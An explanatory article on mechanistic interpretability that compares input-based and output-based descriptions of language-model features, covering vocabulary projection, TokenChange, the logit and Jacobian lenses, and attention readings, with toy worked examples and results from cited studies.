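# Describing Language-Model Features by Their Effects on Output

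## What it means to describe a feature by its effects

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them repeatedly, and predicts the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the model's internal parts do, and much of their work is labeling *features*. A feature is a single neuron, or a direction in the model's internal representation, that researchers treat as one unit and summarize in a short phrase. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of this work, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical labels.

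Almost all existing labels summarize the text that activates a feature. The alternative is to describe a feature by its effects, meaning what the model becomes more likely to write when the feature is active. Sometimes the two descriptions match. For example, a feature that responds to masonry words may also make masonry words more likely. When they differ, a person who has only a label based on activating text can be quite wrong about what turning the feature up will do.

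### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, walks through the largest version of it. The model first replaces each token with a vector of 1,600 numbers. That vector then goes through 48 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so that x becomes x + f(x), where f is the part the layer has learned. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a matrix, the *unembedding*, and gets one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are *logits*, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

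p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

Output-side description relies on the residual stream being a sum and the unembedding being a linear map, apart from a normalization step just before it. Each vector a layer adds therefore contributes directly to the final logits, and one can estimate that contribution by multiplying the vector by the unembedding, without running any text through the model. The estimate leaves out the responses of later layers, which also take the vector as input and may respond to it.

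### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. A neuron is one of the intermediate values inside the feed-forward part. Its incoming weights determine how strongly it activates on a given input. Its outgoing weights form a vector, which is scaled by that activation and added to the stream.

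Neurons make awkward units for labeling because many are *polysemantic*: they activate on several unrelated kinds of text. Feldhus and Kopf trace this to superposition, the tendency of models to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder converts the model's vector x into a long list of activations a_i, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

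x ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i

The constant b is an offset, and d_i is the *decoder direction* of feature i. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries of 16,000 to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are typically non-zero at a time.

An SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature counts as active, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two need not have the same meaning. A neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, whereas an SAE sits outside the model and only picks out a component that is already present. To make an SAE feature affect the output, researchers *amplify* it: they add more of its decoder direction to the model's vector, or fix its activation at a high value, and run the remaining layers on the result.

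In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use a definition that covers both cases. They assume an invertible map from a hidden vector to a list of feature values. A feature is one entry in the list, and its vector is what the inverse map returns for that entry alone.

### Labels from activating text

The standard procedure dates from 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source version for SAE features. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model, in stretches of 256, and recorded every feature's activations. For each feature, they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it was active, marked the tokens where it fired, and noted how strongly. They then gave the passages to an *explainer*, a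 second language model (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct), and asked it for a short description of the pattern.

The description depends on which passages the explainer is given. If it gets only those with the highest activations, it tends to write a crisp description that doesn't cover the weaker ones. Including passages from every level of activation can lead to a label too broad to be informative. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the second approach. Its pipeline sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate the feature, adds a bin of inactive documents, samples from all the bins, and has Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write a description of at most 20 words.

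Researchers usually grade such a label by whether it predicts activation. Paulo and colleagues use a *detection* score, where a model receives the label and a mixture of passages and identifies the ones that activate the feature, and guessing scores about 0.5. The original OpenAI study used a stricter measure, the token-by-token correlation between predicted and actual activations, and most labels scored poorly. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the study's 307,200 neurons reached 0.8.

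Better explainers and better sampling can improve these scores, but the procedure still needs text on which the feature fires. Running a large corpus through the model takes a lot of compute, the model's own training data may not be public, and a feature that never fires on the chosen corpus gets no label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that different corpora can lead to inconsistent labels for the same feature.

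The other, more basic gap is that nobody observes what the feature does at any point in the procedure. The explainer's input shows only when the feature was active, so a reader of the label has to guess its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that neurons with GPT-4-written labels lacked causal influence on the concepts that the labels named. This matters most for *steering*, which means amplifying a feature to change how a model behaves. In their blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to dangerous requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and promotes refusal. "Dangerous requests" would accurately label the text that triggers it. A developer who relied on that label might expect amplifying the feature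 to produce dangerous content, but the model would decline to answer.

### Reading internal vectors as words

Tools for examining the output side are older than automated labeling. In 2020 nostalgebraist applied the last step of GPT-2, which maps the residual stream to the vocabulary, to the stream at intermediate layers. The intermediate vectors often decoded into sensible predictions. After the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", for instance, an earlier layer gave "oreceptor" and a later one gave "oregressive". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, but by the middle of the network the final prediction usually ranked near the top.

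This technique became known as the *logit lens*. It could have failed, because each layer could in principle use its own coordinate system. nostalgebraist suggests that the x + f(x) structure discourages this, but adds that the lens shows only some of what is going on in the network, which may also contain information that doesn't show up in logits over tokens.

The logit lens decodes the whole stream at once, with the contributions of many components mixed together. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made the step to single components. They start from the formula for a feed-forward layer (bias terms omitted):

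FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

K and V are weight matrices, and f is a simple non-linear function. Each row k_i of K is a *key*, which responds to some pattern in the input. The matching row v_i of V is a *value*, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the key's response. Each key and its value form one neuron. In one illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favors the token "while".

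Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 65,536 key-value pairs. Graduate students read the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled keys and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Geva and colleagues also multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix and checked whether the top token was the actual next token in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5 percent.

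That rate is low, but the check is strict, since a single token has to match in a single passage, and a random guess from the vocabulary would succeed 0.0004 percent of the time. The clearest cases are convincing. For example, one value in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and 92 percent of the 50 strongest passages for its key continue with that word, as in "in large part". It is harder to interpret why the lower layers have almost no matches. Geva and colleagues suggest that those layers may use a different coordinate system, in which case multiplying by the output matrix yields noise. Lower-layer neurons may also produce information that later layers use, without directly affecting the next token.

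The same experiments show that a single value vector is a limited guide to the model's actual output. A typical input activates hundreds of pairs in each layer, and the prediction depends on the sum of their contributions. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's combined top token differs from the top token of every individual pair.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) built on the key-value view in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treat a token's representation as a distribution over the vocabulary that changes from layer to layer, and each feed-forward output as an additive update to that distribution. Each update is a sum of smaller updates from individual value vectors, many of which promote a recognizable concept. By intervening on these vectors, they reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half. *Transformer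 Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same decomposition and compares the feed-forward units with SAE features. SAE features also fit the key-value scheme, with the encoder vector as the key and the decoder direction as the value.

### Output features

Some features are best described by their effects. Paulo and colleagues call a feature an *output feature* if it causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in ordinary language. Their example, feature 157 in a 131,000-feature SAE at layer 32 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple theme in common, and its activation-based label gets a detection score of 0.6, compared with a median of about 0.74 for features from SAEs of that size on the same model.

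An input-based description of the feature is that it activates where the next word is likely to relate to reputation. But applying that description to a new passage requires predicting the next word first, which means repeating much of what the model does.

This leads Paulo and colleagues to suggest that finding a feature's input pattern may become very hard as models grow more capable and take on harder tasks, because the explainer must approximate everything the model computes up to that feature. They suggest that the feature's effect on the output could stay simple even then. The evidence so far is thin. It consists of the reputation feature and a slight tendency for features with worse activation-based labels to have effects that are easier to describe.

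Their other argument is that a person who wants to steer a model needs to know that raising the feature causes the property in question, which a correlation with input text cannot establish. They also cite an earlier argument that causal evidence holds up better when the kind of data changes. This seems the stronger of their two arguments, since it does not depend on how future models turn out. However, amplification can push a feature to a level it never reaches on ordinary text, and its effect there may differ from its effect in normal use.

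### Features with two sides

An output-side label can also mislead on its own. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. An explainer given only those sentences would label it as business rivalry. But the feature promotes the concept of war when it is active, so an explainer given only the promoted words would presumably label it as armed conflict. Both labels miss that the feature promotes "war" in business and social settings, where the word appears in phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

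*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B. The words that activate it most include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". When the input names an event, the feature makes a word for the time of that event more likely, as in "election year".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tried to count how often what a feature responds to differs from what it promotes. They sampled 250 SAE features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B and kept the 215 for which their system found both an input-side and an output-side description that passed its checks. In 70.7 percent of these, the two descriptions did not express the same concept. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

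Most of the mismatches are short steps between related ideas, such as from tourism to resorts or from trucks to "freight", so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers sorted the cases with the help of a language model, which leaves room for dispute over where "same concept" ends. They found no supported connection in only about 7 percent of the features, including one that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". In this sample, then, the activating text usually indicates the general subject of a feature's effect, but often not the specific concept.

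Some researchers now show the explainer both the passages that activate a feature and the tokens that the feature promotes, as in the prompt from *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026). For a feature related to reasoning, that prompt also requires the explainer to decide whether the feature's mechanism belongs to the output or to the input.

Three main methods provide the output-side evidence. Vocabulary projection, or VocabProj, applies the unembedding to the feature's direction and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange amplifies the feature on a few prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. The third method amplifies the feature while the model writes freely, then has an explainer summarize the resulting text.

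Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare VocabProj and TokenChange with the activation-based procedure, which they call MaxAct, and test every description against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model writes sentences to fit the description, and the researchers measure whether these activate the feature more than unrelated sentences do. For the output test, they give a language-model judge the description and texts generated while different features were amplified. The description passes if the judge picks the text generated by amplifying the feature it describes.

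## Reading promoted tokens from a feature's direction

Vocabulary projection needs only the model's weights and the feature's direction, so it works even for a feature that never activates on the available text. It treats the direction as if it were the final state of the residual stream and calculates which tokens the model would then favor. Gur-Arieh and colleagues define it as

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

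Here v is the feature's vector, which for an SAE feature is the decoder direction. LayerNorm is the normalization the model applies just before the unembedding W_U, and w contains one score for every token in the vocabulary. A researcher gives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to an explainer.

A toy model with a two-number residual stream and a four-word vocabulary shows the arithmetic. In this example, v = (1, 2), and normalization is left out for now. Each score is the dot product of v with the token's row in W_U. The last column assumes that each token starts with a probability of 25 percent and that the model adds the scores directly to its logits.

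| Token | Row in W_U | Score | Probability with the feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 74% |
| trade | (1, 0) | 1 | 16% |
| the | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | 9% |
| peace | (0, −1) | −2 | 1% |

A token with a positive score is not necessarily promoted. The probability of "trade", for example, falls from 25 to 16 percent even though its score is positive. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a token gains probability only if its score is higher than ln Σ_j p_j exp(w_j), where p_j is token j's probability without the feature and w_j is its score. In this example the threshold is 1.42, and only "war" is above it. Doubling the feature's activation doubles every score and raises the odds of "war" against "peace" from about 90 to 1 to about 8,100 to 1.

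### From a token list to a description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use GPT-4o mini as the explainer and ask it for one specific sentence about the vector's meaning or function. They tell it to disregard any noise in the list, such as unrelated terms, symbols and programming jargon, and not to consider or mention that the words come from different languages.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) lists the top ten tokens for several features in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B. One list contains "your" with various capitalizations and spacings, together with words for "your" or "you" in Lithuanian, Thai and Korean. Instructions to ignore the mixture of languages help in describing this feature, because the tokens share a meaning. The same instructions would hurt if a feature promoted French words on any subject, because the language would then be the whole pattern. Instructions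 to ignore code symbols would likewise hurt the description of a feature that promotes them.

The explainer's descriptions can also go beyond what the token list supports. For a layer-19 feature in Gemma 2 2B, the description listed days, weeks, weekends and months, then added that the feature "likely pertains to scheduling or planning events". For another feature in the same layer, it included self-reflection, purpose and the exploration of identity in literature or philosophy. The TokenChange description of that second feature mentions the term "general", so the philosophical theme may come from a few tokens related to one ordinary word. Anyone who uses these descriptions should keep the raw token list next to them.

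Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried other prompts, including some with worked examples for each model, and saw no significant improvement. They still list sensitivity to the prompt as a limitation of their output-side methods.

### Choosing the vector and the matrix

An SAE feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and each can be projected through the model's unembedding matrix or its *embedding* matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these four projections by the share of descriptions that passed the input test, first in a small experiment and then in a larger one that covered only the decoder. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

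| Projection | Llama 3.1 8B, 64 features | GPT-2 small, 24 features | Gemma 2 2B, 260 features | Llama 3.1 8B, 320 features | GPT-2 small, 120 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, unembedding | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.39) | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.50) | 0.41 (0.35 to 0.47) | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.19) | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.28) |
| Decoder, embedding | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.31) | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.46) | 0.37 (0.31 to 0.43) | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.16) | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.21) |
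| Encoder, unembedding | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.25) | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.46) | – | – | – |
| Encoder, embedding | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.27) | 0.21 (0.08 to 0.42) | – | – | – |

The decoder with the unembedding has the best average in every column, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues adopted it. But the evidence for this choice is weak, because all the intervals within each column overlap. On Llama, this projection also drops from 0.27 in the small sample to 0.14 in the larger one, a drop as large as the widest gap between any two projections.

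The difference between 0.41 and 0.37 for Gemma 2 is also odd. As Liu and Deng note, the model has *tied embeddings*, meaning that its unembedding is its embedding matrix transposed, so the difference can't come from the matrix itself. It presumably comes from the normalization, or from randomness in the explainer and the test sentences.

The input test is an odd way to judge VocabProj, since it measures what activates a feature and VocabProj is supposed to describe what a feature does. A better argument for using the decoder and the unembedding is that amplifying a feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and the model uses the unembedding matrix to produce its token scores.

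### What normalization does to a lone direction

VocabProj applies the model's final normalization to a single direction, whereas a forward pass applies it to the whole residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, this normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the mean first.

In the toy case, the root mean square of (1, 2) is √2.5, or about 1.58. With all gains equal to 1, the four scores become 1.58, 0.63, 0.25 and −1.26, in the same order as before. Unequal gains can change the order. If they are 3 and 0.5, the vector becomes (3, 1) before the division, and "trade" now scores higher than "war".

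Dividing by the root mean square also removes the length of the direction, so a vector ten times as long gets identical scores. When the model runs, the divisor depends on everything else in the residual stream at that position. The scores are therefore useful for ranking tokens, but they don't predict how much a token's logit will rise.

The size of the scores still matters for statistics computed from them. The largest GPT-2 has a stream of 1,600 numbers, so a direction of length 1 has a root mean square of 1/40, and normalization makes its scores about 40 times larger. A softmax over the larger scores is much more peaked. Liu and Deng measured how concentrated each feature's scores are and found that, without normalization, the values clustered near that of a flat distribution.

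They also checked whether normalizing a lone direction distorts rankings. On 128 attention heads in Gemma 2 9B, the average rank correlation between normalized and unnormalized readings ranged from about 0.88 to 0.985, depending on the layer and the type of reading. This is reassuring, but the check used attention readings (described below), not token scores. It also didn't measure the error against the normalization in real contexts, which would require running text through the model.

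### Telling a meaningful list from noise

Every direction, even a random one, has 50 highest-scoring tokens. The distribution of scores across all tokens helps show whether the list is meaningful. If the scores for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean and the fiftieth about 3.1. A token at 10 standard deviations would clearly stand out. Real token vectors are not independent, because related words have similar vectors, so even a meaningless direction may have a few related tokens near the top.

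Three statistics describe the shape of the distribution of token scores. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the scores spread. Skewness is the average of ((w − μ)/σ)³, where w is a token's score and μ is the mean score. It is positive when the long tail is on the promoted side and negative when it is on the suppressed side. Kurtosis, the average of ((w − μ)/σ)⁴, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when there are extreme outliers.

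For SAE features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the token scores usually form a rough bell curve with a few outliers, which are often related words. High kurtosis with a small spread tends to indicate a narrow target such as closing brackets or quotation marks. Positive skew often goes with a larger class, such as digits or verbs in a particular form. Some features have two humps, one for tokens that begin with a space and one for tokens that don't. A list of the top 50 tokens is nearly useless for these features, because they shift the whole vocabulary according to a simple rule and the list shows only the extreme cases. Feature 89 has a milder form of this problem. Its top tokens are pairs of capital letters after a space, but a histogram of all the scores shows that it raises tokens in capitals generally.

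One remedy is to take sets of tokens, such as past-tense verbs or common first names, and test whether a feature ranks the members of a set unusually high. This uses the whole ranking but can only find patterns that somebody thought to include. Overlapping sets can also mislead, since a feature that promotes "walked" will score well for both past-tense verbs and past participles.

Liu and Deng automate the judgment with three measures, none of which requires running text through the model:

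- **Spelling similarity** is the average over pairs of top-ten tokens of 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer token). "http" and "https" differ by one character out of five, so they score 0.8.
- **Embedding similarity** is the average cosine between the embeddings of the top ten tokens.
- **Entropy** is −Σ p_i ln p_i over the top 100 tokens, where the p_i come from a softmax of their scores. A low value means that a few tokens dominate.

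For each measure, they set the cutoff at the median for features about two-thirds of the way through the model, and they call a feature *semantic* if it passes all three. On average across layers, 24 percent of features pass in Gemma 2 2B, 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 21 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, and in Gemma 2 2B, moving them from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the pass rate from 50 to 10 percent. The pattern across layers is much more stable, so the measures are better for comparing layers than for counting meaningful features.

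The spelling criterion is also rather narrow. A feature that promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai may fail it, although a person would see the theme at once.

As a check, Liu and Deng showed Llama 3 70B Instruct the top five tokens for each feature in a large sample and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed well with the three measures, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the sample included only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three. It left out features that passed some and failed others, where a classifier is most likely to go wrong.

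They also tested whether a coherent list predicts an effect on the model. For each of 100 semantic features per layer, they took the text that activates the feature most and set the feature's activation to zero at its peak. They then measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. Where possible, they compared this change with the effect of zeroing a non-semantic feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of almost the same length.

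Removing the semantic feature changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for the comparison feature. In Gemma 2 9B, the median change of 0.82 in layer 20 changed the odds by a factor of about 2.3, and the median change of 7.1 in layer 40 changed them by a factor of more than 1,200.

The comparison slightly favors the method, because the token always came from the semantic feature's own list, and an unrelated feature has no reason to affect it. But the semantic features also changed the whole next-token distribution far more, with a median KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, compared with at most 0.005 for the comparison features. An incoherent list therefore often means that the feature has little direct effect on the next token, not just that its theme is hard to spot. The logit results give only the absolute size of the changes, so they don't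 confirm that the top tokens' logits increase.

### Where the list misleads

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj's descriptions did worst on the output test in early layers and improved gradually with depth. The formula ignores how later layers respond to the feature, and early features have the most layers after them. In Llama, Liu and Deng found that almost no features in the first layers had coherent token lists, but more than half did by the last layer.

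In a model with tied embeddings, the failure can be harder to notice. Liu and Deng's pass rate for Gemma is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. An early feature may have a coherent list simply because its direction still resembles the embedding of the current input word. With tied embeddings, the projection then returns that word whether or not the feature makes the model output it. Still, early lists in Gemma do partly reflect effects on output. In layer 5 of the 9B model, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 1.36, against 0.04 for the comparison feature.

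VocabProj also does less well on features from feed-forward layers, usually called MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that scores on the output test reach only 45 to 50 percent for these features, compared with about 66 percent for features from the residual stream. A judge picking at random would get 33 percent. They suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because each feed-forward layer changes the stream only gradually. If that's right, the problem isn't specific to VocabProj, and a better way of reading the vector wouldn't entirely remove it.

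Some features are unrelated to any word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite positional features, which respond to where a token is in the text. The projection still returns 50 tokens for these features, and the explainer, which is instructed to find a cohesive theme, may well describe one that doesn't exist. The problem is less severe for concepts that need several tokens, since the list may contain recognizable fragments.

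Suppressed tokens cause a different kind of error. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the explainer tokens from both ends of the ranking and, for simplicity, don't distinguish between promoted and suppressed concepts. In the toy case, the explainer would get both "war" and "peace" and might write "war and peace", although the feature makes "peace" far less likely. That description would name the right subject but wouldn't help predict the effect of amplifying the feature.

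For an SAE feature whose activation can't be negative, a simple fix is to label the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens separately. In models such as Llama, a neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the neuron suppresses the tokens it would otherwise promote, and vice versa. The explainer therefore also needs the sign that the activation usually has when the neuron affects the output.

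### Adding the encoder and the next attention layer

A feature can also affect the output by changing which positions the model takes information from. Attention compares a *query* vector, computed at the current position, with a *key* vector at each position it can access, and takes more information from positions whose keys match the query. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices W_Q and W_K for computing these vectors. A feature that alters queries or keys may have a precise function and still produce a meaningless token list.

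Liu and Deng therefore read each SAE feature in four ways. They multiply its encoder vector by the embedding to estimate which input tokens activate it, and they use the VocabProj formula for the tokens it promotes. They also pass its decoder direction through the next layer's normalization and multiply it by each head's W_Q and W_K. For feature i as query and feature j as key, the match is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

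where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax over all possible keys j converts these scores into shares of attention.

Liu and Deng call a feature a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, more than 95 percent of its attention goes to ten other features. Query specialists make up 54 percent of the features in Gemma 2 9B and about 10 percent of those in Llama 3.1 8B. A *key hub* is a feature that gets, on average, more than 25 percent of the attention from its ten strongest queries. Key hubs make up 6 percent of the features in Gemma and 1 percent of those in Llama.

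The percentages come from a simulated competition among all the features in a dictionary, but only a small fraction of them would be active on real text. The score also has no term for the distance between two positions. The counts are therefore rough, though experiments on real text support the classification. Zeroing a query specialist changed the attention pattern in the predicted head far more than zeroing a matched feature did, with median ratios of 43 to 2,161 depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, the ratios were 9 to 37.

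The encoder reading is especially useful in Llama, whose embedding and unembedding are separate matrices. Under this reading, many early features have coherent token lists, but almost none do after the first third of the model. Coherent VocabProj lists instead become more common in later layers. A researcher who used only VocabProj would dismiss most early Llama features as noise, even though many of them respond to a specific input token.

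In Gemma, features without a coherent token list tend to have stronger attention scores than features with one. This fits the idea that features without a list affect the model by means other than directly promoting tokens, although the two groups overlap a great deal. In early Llama layers the relationship can reverse, and features that recognize input tokens can have the stronger attention scores.

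A query or key reading doesn't supply a label, because it returns numbers and pairs of other features that also need descriptions. In practice, it helps identify features that VocabProj can't describe. When a feature has a scattered token list and strong attention readings, it is reasonable to conclude that VocabProj doesn't apply and to discard any description based on the list.

### Correcting for the layers in between

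The early-layer problem comes from treating an intermediate vector as if it were in its final form. Researchers first tried to fix this with the *tuned lens*, which learns a linear map for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final predictions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that when the model is working through an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the eventual output instead of that step. This makes it a poor guide to what a middle-layer vector contributes.

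Their alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final residual stream. They compute these derivatives on 1,000 prompts and average them into one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers every starting position t and every position t′ from t onward. To read a feature with direction v, one multiplies it by this matrix before the usual steps:

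w = W_U · norm(J_ℓ v)

VocabProj is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, meaning that the later layers leave the direction unchanged on average. In the toy case, this assumption fails if the later layers keep the first number of the stream and reverse the sign of the second. J_ℓ then turns (1, 2) into (1, −2). "Peace" scores 2 and "war" scores −1.5, so VocabProj gets the feature's effect backwards.

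Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens also picks up some of what a feature does through attention, which VocabProj misses entirely.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens finds interpretable content that the logit lens doesn't. In one experiment, they asked the model to evaluate 3² − 2 mentally while it copied an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian lens returned "nine" at intermediate layers, "seven" at later ones, and then the next piece of the copied sentence.

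They also tested whether the directions the lens finds affect what the model writes. They took vectors for whole concepts and split each into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. Then they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and to name it. At every token position, they replaced the vector for the chosen item with the vector for another. When they made this replacement using only the part built from lens directions, the new item reached the model's top five candidates in 59 percent of trials. When they used only the remainder, it did so in 5 percent, even though the remainder typically held about 93 percent of the vector's variance. This supports the view that the lens describes effects on output, at least for things the model can name.

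The Jacobian lens is probably the better projection for middle layers. The evidence for SAE features is indirect, because these experiments tested whole activations and concept vectors, not written feature descriptions under the output test. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the plain logit lens captures much of the same structure, though somewhat less reliably. There is little reason to replace it in the last few layers.

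The Jacobian lens gives noisy readouts through roughly the first third of the model, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. It averages over contexts, which hides effects that depend on context. A feature that promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half could appear to do nothing. The lens also relies on derivatives, which describe the effects of small changes, whereas amplifying a feature often makes large ones.

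*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, runs the lens on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and two Qwen2.5 models on a laptop. Its core calculation agrees to within about 1 to 2 percent with a direct check that perturbs the model slightly and measures the result. J_ℓ is the same for every feature in a layer, so a researcher needs to compute it only once per layer. Each feature then requires one extra matrix multiplication.

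## Measuring which tokens change when a feature is amplified

TokenChange replaces VocabProj's estimate from the weights with a measurement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use these steps:

1. Sample 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text.
2. Run the model on them and record the logit of every vocabulary token at every position.
3. Clamp the feature's activation to a high value m, which takes some care to choose, and run the same prompts again.
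4. For each vocabulary token, average the change in its logit over all positions and prompts.
5. Give the 20 most raised and 20 most lowered tokens to GPT-4o mini, which writes the description.

The result for token i is

Δ_i = (1/N) Σ_p,t [z_i(p, t; feature at m) − z_i(p, t)]

where p is the prompt, t is the position and N is 32 × 32 = 1,024. The run without the clamp is the same for every feature, so a researcher needs to do it only once per model.

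The model processes fixed text during this procedure instead of generating its own, and the list shows how its next-token predictions shift. The list therefore doesn't include effects that build up when a model continues from its own altered output.

### Direct and total effects

Amplifying a feature affects the logits both directly and through its effect on later layers. TokenChange measures this *total effect*, whereas VocabProj estimates only the *direct effect*.

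The toy model from the previous section shows how they can differ. As before, the feature adds (1, 2) to the stream, and the model omits normalization. Suppose a neuron in a later layer responds to the feature by adding (0, −3), but only in half of all contexts.

| Token | Direct effect | Added by the later neuron | Total where the neuron responds | Average over all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
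| war | 2.5 | −3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| trade | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| peace | −2 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |

VocabProj gives the direct effects and ranks "war" far above every other token. But where the later neuron responds, the feature makes the model less likely to write "war". TokenChange gives the averages in the last column, where "war" and "trade" are tied.

In real models, the gap between direct and total effects should be widest in early layers, which have the most layers after them. Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence that the gap matters. In tasks where the model works through an unspoken intermediate concept, they removed the part of the residual stream along a lens's direction for that concept. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction, which accounts for later layers, changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the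 logit lens's direction.

Some of the indirect effect passes through attention. TokenChange includes this part without extra work, because the whole model runs.

### What makes the method causal

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange a causal intervention. "Correlative" is a loose description, since VocabProj measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with each token's unembedding vector and doesn't calculate a correlation over data. This alignment contributes to the output, but VocabProj doesn't check whether later layers cancel or outweigh it. With TokenChange, the researcher changes the feature in a running model and records the effect on the output.

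*WriteSAE* (2026) compares changes predicted from the weights with measured changes, in a model that carries information forward in a recurrent state. The researchers used the weights to calculate a direction that should raise a chosen token's logit, wrote it into the state at one position, and measured the result. In 2,000 trials, the direction of the change matched the prediction 84.6 percent of the time, and the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.08, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. The weights therefore predicted the sign and typical size of the effect well, but were poor at predicting which effects would be large. Features in a transformer may behave differently, but the same kind of error is possible wherever context affects the size of a change.

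TokenChange's causal evidence is also limited to one set of prompts and one clamp value, m, which may be far above the feature's usual activation.

### Ranking by logits or by probabilities

The tokens whose logits rise most are not always the ones that gain the most probability. Suppose the toy model starts with the logits below and amplification adds the feature's direct effects once, with no response from later layers.

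| Token | Logit before | Logit change | Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | 0 | +2.5 | 4% | 24.5% | +20.5 |
| trade | 1 | +1 | 11% | 15% | +3.9 |
| the | 3 | +0.4 | 81% | 60% | −20.7 |
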